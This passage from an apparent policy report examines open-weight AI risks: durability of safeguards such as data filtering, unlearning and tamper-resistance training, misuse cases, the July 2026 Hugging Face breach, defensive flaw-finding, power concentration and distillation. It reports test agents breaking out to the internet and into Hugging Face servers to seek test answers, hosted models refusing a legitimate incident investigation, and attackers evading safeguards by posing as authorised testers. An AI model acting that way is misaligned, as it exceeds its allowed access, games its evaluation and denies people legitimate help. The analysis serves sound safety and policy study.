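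The filter failed when the team supplied the missing information in the prompt. The team gave the models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage from a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Someone could therefore get round the filter by connecting a filtered model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search engine could find the papers anyway, so the model would add little. Casper and colleagues think the filter might still help, because human experts search technical literature better than novices do and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

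O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on documents full of false biology, hoping that a model taught falsehoods would be harder to retrain than one that only lacked the knowledge. This did not help, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### Less favourable results, and larger models

OpenAI gained little from filtering gpt-oss's training data. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. After further training removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

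The two results conflict less than they appear to. The same facts usually appear in many documents, so a model can still learn them after a filter removes half of those documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their subject. Wallace and colleagues also had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare it with. Their result is good evidence against mild filtering but weak evidence against strict filtering. However, gpt-oss is far more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody has shown that strict filtering would have worked on it.

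Several teams have since tested how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing individual words and phrases with removing whole documents. Removing words and phrases left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both effects grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

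These results concern how well filtering keeps knowledge out in the first place. On how long it stays out, the newer experiments are less encouraging than *Deep Ignorance*:

| Experiment | Largest model | Material left out | Retraining tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | biology close to weapons research | resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | medicine | whole-document filtering took 1.5 times as much to undo as unlearning, word-level filtering 13 times |
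| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | proteins from viruses | undone for $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | medicine | undone with 0.1 million tokens |

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release them with open weights. Filtering made the larger models worse at predictions about viruses and left other predictions almost unchanged, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The last row covers *DETER*, in which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

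That last figure is about three thousand times smaller than the one from *Deep Ignorance*. The use of different measures probably explains much of the gap. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes their text easier to predict, long before it can answer specialist questions. The question-based measure is closer to what matters for misuse, but only *Deep Ignorance* used it to test retraining on this scale.

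The long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* are less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one would cost about $50, if the attacker already had suitable documents and knew how to use them.

It is unclear whether larger models would be harder to retrain. In the protein models, the filter became much harder to undo as size increased, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training. The largest models in the table have 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large, so any prediction for models of that size is a long extrapolation.

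### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering can't help a developer who has already trained a model unless they repeat the training, which could be very expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge from the finished model. One common method, RMU, trains the model to produce meaningless activations for text on the unwanted subject while keeping its activations for other text much the same. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, works similarly.

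Unlearning can initially work at least as well as filtering, but retraining can quickly undo it. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but it rapidly stopped working when the model was retrained on Wikipedia articles that contained nothing about weapons. Those articles could hardly have taught the model dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have been there all along. Rathi and Radford saw something similar with RMU: their unlearned models started out much worse at medicine than the filtered ones, then recovered almost as soon as retraining began.

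Unlearning did have one advantage over filtering, in that models with circuit breaking failed to answer the biology questions even when given the relevant passage. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall. But when the team retrained a model and also supplied the passage, every defence failed, including the combination.

Glarou and Jaggi tried unlearning during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed training on about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In their smallest model it was only three times as many, so the trend with size is promising. Still, 2.1 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth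 of the model's pretraining text.

Roland and colleagues keep the knowledge in the model but confine it to small added modules, each trained to specialise in a subject such as virology or nuclear physics. Deleting a module removes most of what the model knows about its subject. The reduced model then resists relearning it about as well as a model trained on filtered data, at least against an attacker with only half a million tokens of data. A developer could give the full model to vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the virology module, and one training run would produce both versions. The team tested real subjects on models of up to 5 billion parameters, so this method too is not yet ready for use in a product.

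### Training a model to resist tampering

The most direct remedy is for the developer, during safety training, to repeatedly simulate attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away and adjust the weights so that these attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one such method, TAR, as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks the researchers had tried, and concluded that progress on the problem was achievable.

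O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because two earlier teams had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. Hossain and colleagues included TAR and four other specially defended versions of a Llama 3 model among their 21 models, and all five went above 0.74, as did the rest. Casper and colleagues describe this as the usual pattern, in which inventors of a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training, but the best methods last only several hundred steps when others test them.

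Attackers can bypass some defences without retraining the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, showed that simple, well-known strategies without fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on protected models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

One cause is that a developer trains the model against only a few kinds of attack, while an attacker can choose any kind and keep trying until one works. A deeper cause, according to Kuo and colleagues, is that these models still hold the harmful knowledge from pretraining. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or starting during pretraining, but they acknowledge that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits.

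### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it worked for biology when other teams had mixed results with rude or abusive text. A model can be abusive without any specialist knowledge, and may even need examples of abuse to recognise it. Much dangerous biology depends on specialist facts, and a model without them can still write letters, summarise contracts or repair software. Filtering mainly disadvantages people such as vaccine researchers, who need some of the same facts.

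Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the program does, and it learns to do this from ordinary code. Removing only texts about security from the training data would leave that skill in place. A developer who also removed all the ordinary code would lose one of the model's main uses. A lack of security knowledge was seldom the reason gpt-oss failed OpenAI's simulated network attacks. GLM-5.3 improved at hacking by practising on tasks that a computer could check, and other developers or a well-funded attacker could train a filtered model the same way.

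Attack and defence also draw on the same knowledge. To repair a flaw, an engineer usually has to find it and show that it is real, which are also the first steps of an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the break-in of July 2026, and a model with no knowledge of attacks would have been little help. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive ability as an open question for filtering.

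For hacking, the most durable kind of safeguard has the least evidence supporting it. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable modules, but they trained that module on academic papers about the subject and, after removing it, measured how well the model predicted such papers. This measurement does not show whether the model had become any worse at breaking into a computer.

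### How much resistance would be enough

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems, from the choice of training data to the tracking of modified copies. Casper and O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, both helped to write this list, so its favourable view of filtering is partly a view of their own research. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that filters have to work in many languages and on images, and that a mistake may show up only at the end of an expensive training run. Nobody can yet predict when a model will work out something dangerous from harmless documents. No existing safeguard both stops a model from using dangerous information in a prompt and survives tampering.

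Another problem that Casper and colleagues raise concerns split deployment, in which the developer publishes most of a model and keeps the rest on its own servers, so that users can run it only with the developer's cooperation. But attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and sending data back and forth slows the model. The researchers treat the method as a possible step towards full release.

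Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. For six of them, the developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, often in just a few sentences. None mentioned training against tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Some of the others may have done such work without describing it.

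No safeguard in the weights can be permanent, so the practical aim is to make tampering too much trouble for people who would do harm. Casper and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether this is possible. The number of training steps needed to remove a safeguard is a poor measure of how well it deters tampering, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand, as O'Brien and colleagues admit, and the extra computing costs very little.

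Getting good training data may be a more serious obstacle. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But this depends on the subject, since the virus sequences used to undo the filter in the protein models are mostly public.

A safeguard also has to stop more than the typical criminal. Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups will be able to retrain the largest open models, because of the hardware required, but they point out that one such group can publish its modified version for everyone else. A safeguard that stops 99 attackers out of 100 may therefore fail completely if the remaining one shares the modified model.

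OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that developers should test a reasonable range of the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. In a demanding version of that test, outside experts would have the full-size model, a realistic budget, good data and a search engine, and would try to get more dangerous help from the model than existing open models provide. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining the longest, but their safeguards failed once testers could also put the right passage in the prompt.

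## Whether open models help attackers or defenders more

Anyone determined enough can remove an open model's safeguards, but defenders can download the same model. The signatories of the July 2026 letter expect openness to help defenders more than attackers, and Amodei disputes this. Which side benefits more depends in large part on how easily people can fix the weaknesses attackers exploit, and that varies greatly between kinds of harm.

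### When publishing helps defenders

Seger and colleagues borrowed their framework from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who developed it in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* in response to the argument over GPT-2. They noticed that both sides had taken their ideas from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the same practice suits AI.

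Publishing knowledge helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have got it otherwise. It therefore most helps attackers with moderate skills, who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Publishing a model's weights makes this group large, because running a model costs far less than training one.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions, and also whether more people will work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and what it would cost to get it to everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can repair it in one place, but when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

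Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that similar work is already public. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have used its finding that gpt-oss was little more dangerous than existing open models to justify releasing it.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a release could harm security on balance and still be worthwhile.

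### Why software, biology and images differ

The case for publication is strongest for software flaws, because attackers often find them independently, a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, and many programs install patches automatically. But no patch can remove a published model's ability to find flaws, so defenders benefit only if they search their own code and fix the flaws they find before attackers exploit them.

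Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that there is still no vaccine for HIV. Amodei argues that even where a vaccine is possible, producing and delivering it would take years. Open models could speed up vaccine research but not production or delivery. The evidence of danger comes from tests rather than attacks, so the argument for caution is based on how bad a single successful attack could be.

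With fake sexual images, the harm begins as soon as someone makes and shares the picture. Platforms can remove a picture once it is detected, but other people may already have seen or copied it. Defenders gain little from having access to the image generator. They can use it to train detection software, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. The developers of Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, found that the articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards.

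Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that many AI attacks exploit ordinary social habits, which a software update can't fix. In one early case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People identify one another by voice because it is useful, and they would be worse off if they stopped.

### Recorded misuse of open models

The clearest harm so far is AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children, most often made with modified open-weight image generators. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and works to remove them, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which the charity recorded age and gender, and it says some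 images showed children under two.

These totals do not separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones, and they depend partly on how hard the IWF looks. They also count images rather than victims. The IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reports that hundreds of British under-18s who sought help over sexual images of themselves said the images were faked or manipulated.

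Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Criminals may no longer need to buy such tools. The Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June 2026 that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Some simply told it they wanted to protect their company from attack. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was still poor, because few criminals had the skill to use the models well.

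The most serious reported hacking case is an attack on Taiwan's government, which the Israeli security company Dream described in August 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, suspected Chinese hackers took more than 2,500 personnel records. Their system searched for techniques suited to its targets, corrected its own mistakes, and then scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says the system could coordinate up to eight AI agents at once, and that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without blaming any state.

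The case is weaker evidence about open weights than it first appears. CyberScoop says the hackers used open-source models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are frameworks for organising the work of AI agents. The hackers also got past the safeguards by presenting the job as authorised security testing, which people also try with hosted models. Dream stressed that building such a system takes far more work than running a model.

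Hardware costs may not hold criminals back for long either. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over models left exposed online, then uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

### Misuse of closed models, and what nobody sees

Attackers have used closed models in much the same way. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted a hacking campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) repeated the company's description of it as the first documented fully automated cyberattack. The Taipei Times (2025) called it "largely automated", which seems more accurate, since CyberScoop notes that it still needed significant human work.

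Anthropic could see the misuse of Claude and intervene, while Dream learned of the Taiwan operation from nearly 1,400 files in an online archive. If the hackers had been more careful with those files, the public might never have heard about the AI system.

Open and closed models are almost impossible to compare by counting incidents. Misuse of closed models is more likely to be recorded, because the companies that host them have logs to search. Investigators may find a victim, a stolen file or a faked picture without learning which model was used. A short list of attacks with open models could therefore mean either that criminals rarely use them or that those who do are rarely caught. Defensive use also goes mostly unrecorded, because a company that repairs its software with a downloaded model has no reason to announce it.

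### The Hugging Face breach

The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 is often cited as proof that defenders need open models. Both companies involved have published accounts, so the main facts are fairly clear.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) says the models guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and tried to get them.

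| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | AI agents in the test begin reaching the internet through a previously unknown flaw |
| 11–13 July | agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | an alert leads OpenAI to investigate the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
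| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder also reached some internal datasets, but that the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and then set out to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models, which it does not name, through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen passwords and other sensitive material,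 inside the company.

This is good evidence that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but it is a single case, from a company whose business is built around open models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. If Hugging Face had been in such a programme before the attack, the refusals might not have been a problem, though it would still have had to send its logs to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

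The attack used closed models, but it does not show that closed release is more dangerous in general. No customer was misusing a hosted service, and OpenAI had deliberately removed protections that it says would have flagged the behaviour. The incident does, however, weaken the assumption that a developer will notice what its models are doing. OpenAI's staff had investigated suspicious activity from the same test on 27 June and decided not to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before an alert led OpenAI to the cause.

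### What defenders have found

The largest defensive results come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, after about a month of work, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

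Z.ai makes a similar claim for its GLM models. According to Axios, the company credits them with finding more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and rates over 1,000 of the flaws as high or critical severity.

Neither total measures what defenders gain from downloadable weights, because Glasswing's partners used a closed model and Z.ai published its figure while GLM-5.3's weights were still private. Glasswing suggests that a developer can give defenders much of the benefit without equipping attackers, at least for a time. But small projects outside the chosen group get less help, as Z.ai complained.

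Others shared Epoch AI's doubt that Mythos was much better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that it was and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures without the details. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. If they are right, restricting one model hinders both defenders and attackers less.

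Anthropic may also have overstated how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for the published open-source findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the comparison against Anthropic's public records.

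### From finding a flaw to repairing it

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic publicly tracks what has happened to the flaws its models find in open-source software, which are counted separately from the partners' 10,000.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
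| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent. But maintainers received reports much faster than they released patches, so the backlog roughly tripled. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a copy of which Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

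The real backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without independent checks will be false alarms. Garrity also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent in late August, when its summary counted 421 patched flaws but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later lowered some totals after finding many duplicates among its reports.

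Even with generous allowances, flaws are being fixed much more slowly than they are found. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for this: maintainers were still within the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was undercounting patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the flaws reported by then, so the first reason cannot explain any that are still unrepaired.

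Organisations that own their code are much better at repairing flaws in it. Mozilla repaired all 271 of the Firefox flaws. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who must confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else.

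A patch then has to reach every computer that runs the software. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a repair, and warns that this does not mean users have widely installed it. Shevlane and Dafoe took a favourable view of software because they assumed that repairs are quick to write and easy to spread, but it now looks doubtful that repairs to much open-source software are quick to write.

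This affects how useful the delay before GLM-5.3 was. The model's hacking ability is roughly equal to Mythos Preview's, and when Z.ai published its weights in late August, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Nobody knows how many of those flaws GLM-5.3 could find, but different searchers sometimes find the same ones. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

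Some called October's wave of critical flaw disclosures "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and noted that emergency security teams were under strain. He also thought the strain could be a sign that the system was working, with more people trying to repair the internet. Disclosures rise when either defenders or attackers search harder, so the wave does not show which side gained more, or whether open models caused it.

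Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software much safer eventually, because developers will catch flaws before release. It considers the period until then dangerous, because people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly. During that period, a downloadable model probably helps a well-staffed company that can search and fix its own code, but leaves users of neglected software more exposed. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, but many maintainers of such projects already have more reports than they can handle, and would gain more from help writing and testing fixes.

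## Whether open release spreads power

Many supporters of open release think the best reason to publish weights is to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Control over AI can bring three kinds of power. A company with few competitors can set prices and make it hard for customers to leave. A company that hosts a model can decide what people may use it for. A country whose companies make the best models can gain influence over countries that rely on them.

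### Prices and suppliers

One argument is that open release keeps prices down, because rival hosts can offer the same model and customers can switch between them. CSET adds that more companies can enter the market because anyone can inspect and alter the weights.

Many people use open models. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, according to a16z. A study of traffic on OpenRouter found that Chinese open models made up as much as 30 per cent of use there in some weeks of 2025, though a16z wrongly presents this as a share of all AI use.

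Small companies evidently value these models. When American officials considered limiting Chinese open-weight models in 2026, an association of 200 small companies and a coalition of more than 20 large ones urged them not to. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the Open Source Initiative expects most of the cost of such limits to fall on start-ups and other businesses that have built on open models. The Initiative exists to promote open source, but small companies are unlikely to lobby for models they do not need.

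None of this shows how many customers have left a closed model for an open one. Much of the growth may be new work that nobody would have paid a closed developer to do. Open models could also lower prices for people who never use them, because closed developers know their customers could leave. This effect is hard to measure and is probably weakest for customers who need the best model.

### Chips, data and cloud services

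The best-known objection is that open models leave the most important resources under the control of the same companies. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that companies often use the word "open" more as an aspiration or as marketing than as a technical description. The version published in *Nature* in 2024, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, examines the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to build and run AI, and concludes that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in the industry.

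A developer of open models still needs thousands of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs. It also needs data, people to label and check it, and a framework such as PyTorch, which Meta created. The people who use its models often rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A start-up that replaces a closed model with K3 and runs it on rented Nvidia chips no longer depends on one large supplier but still pays others. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* adds that people who get only the weights still lack what they need to build the next model.

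Events in November 2026 supported the objection. A new American rule made it harder for Chinese companies to use large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who said that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expected to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A foreign government may therefore be able to halve the pace of the company that makes the leading open-weight model.

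Defenders of open models can reply that this dependence mainly affects new models. No government can take K3 away from a hospital that already has the files and the machines to run it. Smaller models need much less hardware, and many of the two million open models on Hugging Face run on a laptop, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Developers can also use fewer chips. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

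Widder and colleagues are right that publishing weights does not weaken Nvidia, and it may well help Nvidia sell more chips. But supporters of openness can accept this and still claim that publishing weights weakens the companies that sell access to models. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not large technology companies, yet their models came close to the best closed ones and gave customers an alternative.

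### What people may do with a model

A company that hosts a closed model decides who can use it and for what. Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos Preview, and providers' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use closed models to investigate a break-in. Governments can also use this control. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, while anyone abroad who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

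Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with the hardware decide how to use it. Hospitals gain that freedom, and so do people who make sexual images of children. Supporters of openness who talk about spreading power and opponents who talk about losing control are often describing the same change. Whether it is good depends on how much harm the extra users can do, so for a very dangerous model, showing that release spreads power does not settle whether release is safe.

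The original developer keeps some influence. It chose the training data and the model's default behaviour, and many users will never change either.

### Bostrom's argument of 2017

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered in 2017 what openness would do once AI became extremely advanced. By openness he mostly meant publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. His argument runs as follows:

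1. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people use the technology sooner.
2. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader.
3. A leader with a small margin cannot pause for safety work without losing its lead. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished.
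4. Such a leader also cannot afford a safety measure that weakens its system, for instance by making it run a hundred times slower.
5. With many capable developers, it is less likely that one of them will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. In the long term, he worried most about losing the ability to slow down. He also doubted Elon Musk's argument, made when Musk helped to found OpenAI, that spreading AI widely would keep people safe. Systems copied from the same design may all have the same fault. And if some future weapon is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, each additional group that can build it makes a disaster more likely.

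He also gave arguments for openness. Developers get clearer feedback on what their systems can do than on whether they are safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders may correct that bias, so he favoured sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a project's goals and plans. The case for openness also depends on whose interests count. People alive today gain if openness brings the benefits of AI sooner, but someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe. He called his conclusions tentative.

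The first two steps have held up well. Open models have spread widely, and Epoch AI found that the best ones trailed closed models by about four months on average in early 2026. Published weights give people more than the code and ideas Bostrom had in mind, because they include the results of a training run those people could not have afforded. But openness only partly explains the narrow gap, since the leading American developers keep their weights private and others have still been able to learn from their models' answers.

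The evidence on pausing is mixed. If a developer with a four-month lead over open models stopped for the six months in Bostrom's example, open models would be about two months ahead by the end, assuming they kept improving at the same rate without newer closed models to learn from. Yet Anthropic waited nine weeks before putting a model of Mythos Preview's class on general sale. It kept developing new models during that time, so it gave up income but not necessarily its lead. A developer's closest competitors may also be other closed companies, in which case banning open weights would not give it much more time.

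No company has a monopoly so far, which fits the fifth step, but several closed developers compete and would do so even without open models. Bostrom was also writing about systems far beyond human ability, and his prediction about them has not been tested.

He was more clearly right that computing power would matter more once algorithms were widely shared. He expected this to favour existing governments and rich companies, because they can buy or control computers more easily than they can make a scientific breakthrough. Small groups might still win if the last step to advanced AI was a single clever idea. The troubles of Chinese developers in November 2026 suggest that computing power is currently the tighter limit.

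Bostrom also noticed that a project's openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share advanced AI if it can change its policy at any time. It could publish its work early on, when the risks are low, and close later. OpenAI's leaders had discussed this plan in private a year earlier, and Meta showed the same problem when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

### American and Chinese models

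In July 2025 the American government made encouraging open-source and open-weight AI a priority of its AI Action Plan, and China's plan, published soon afterwards, also emphasised open source, according to VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority*. American advocates argue that the two countries are competing to supply the models that everyone else builds on. A government that wants AI under its own control will look for weights it can download. A contributor to the Washington Examiner writes that such a government will choose a Chinese model if American companies offer nothing good enough. Brookings warns that rules penalising open weights in the United States would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

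The adoption figures support the prediction that people will use Chinese models, but it is less clear how much power China gains from this. China cannot switch off a model that runs on somebody else's computers, so a downloaded model gives it less control than a hosted service. It might still gain influence through later versions, the tools people build around its models and the business the models bring to Chinese cloud companies. But anyone who fears dependence on these models must accept that open weights do not make users fully independent, which weakens part of their own case for openness.

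The opposing argument is that publishing weights helps rivals. An American developer that publishes a model gives it to the Chinese army as well as to American start-ups, and Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will gain a lasting military advantage from AI. The strength of this argument depends on the model. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was much weaker than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, so it offered China little it did not already have. Publishing the strongest closed American model would give China much more.

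Closed models can help rivals too. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, some of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had trained small, specialised systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even though the models' weights were private. The small systems could run locally, without the computing power needed to build a leading model.

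Restricting American open models would also do little to stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* notes that foreign open models would remain available whatever limits the United States placed on its own developers. An essay on Just Security argues that the whole American strategy of controlling access to essential technologies is outdated. That now seems too strong, because by November limits on chips were threatening to slow China's developers, though limits on American weights probably would not have done so.

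### How distillation works, and who is accused of it

Chinese developers have partly made up for their lack of chips by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains its own model, called the student, to imitate the rest. A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually receive only the text, which contains less information but is still useful.

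Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experts, experiments and training that produced the answers. The student still needs its own basic training, so the method requires fewer chips but still some. The practice has spread from academic research to commercial development, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). That article covers the investigation in Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Companies write software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the results for training.

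Anthropic and the American government made three main accusations in 2026:

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot | more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts |
| June | Anthropic | operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory | more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
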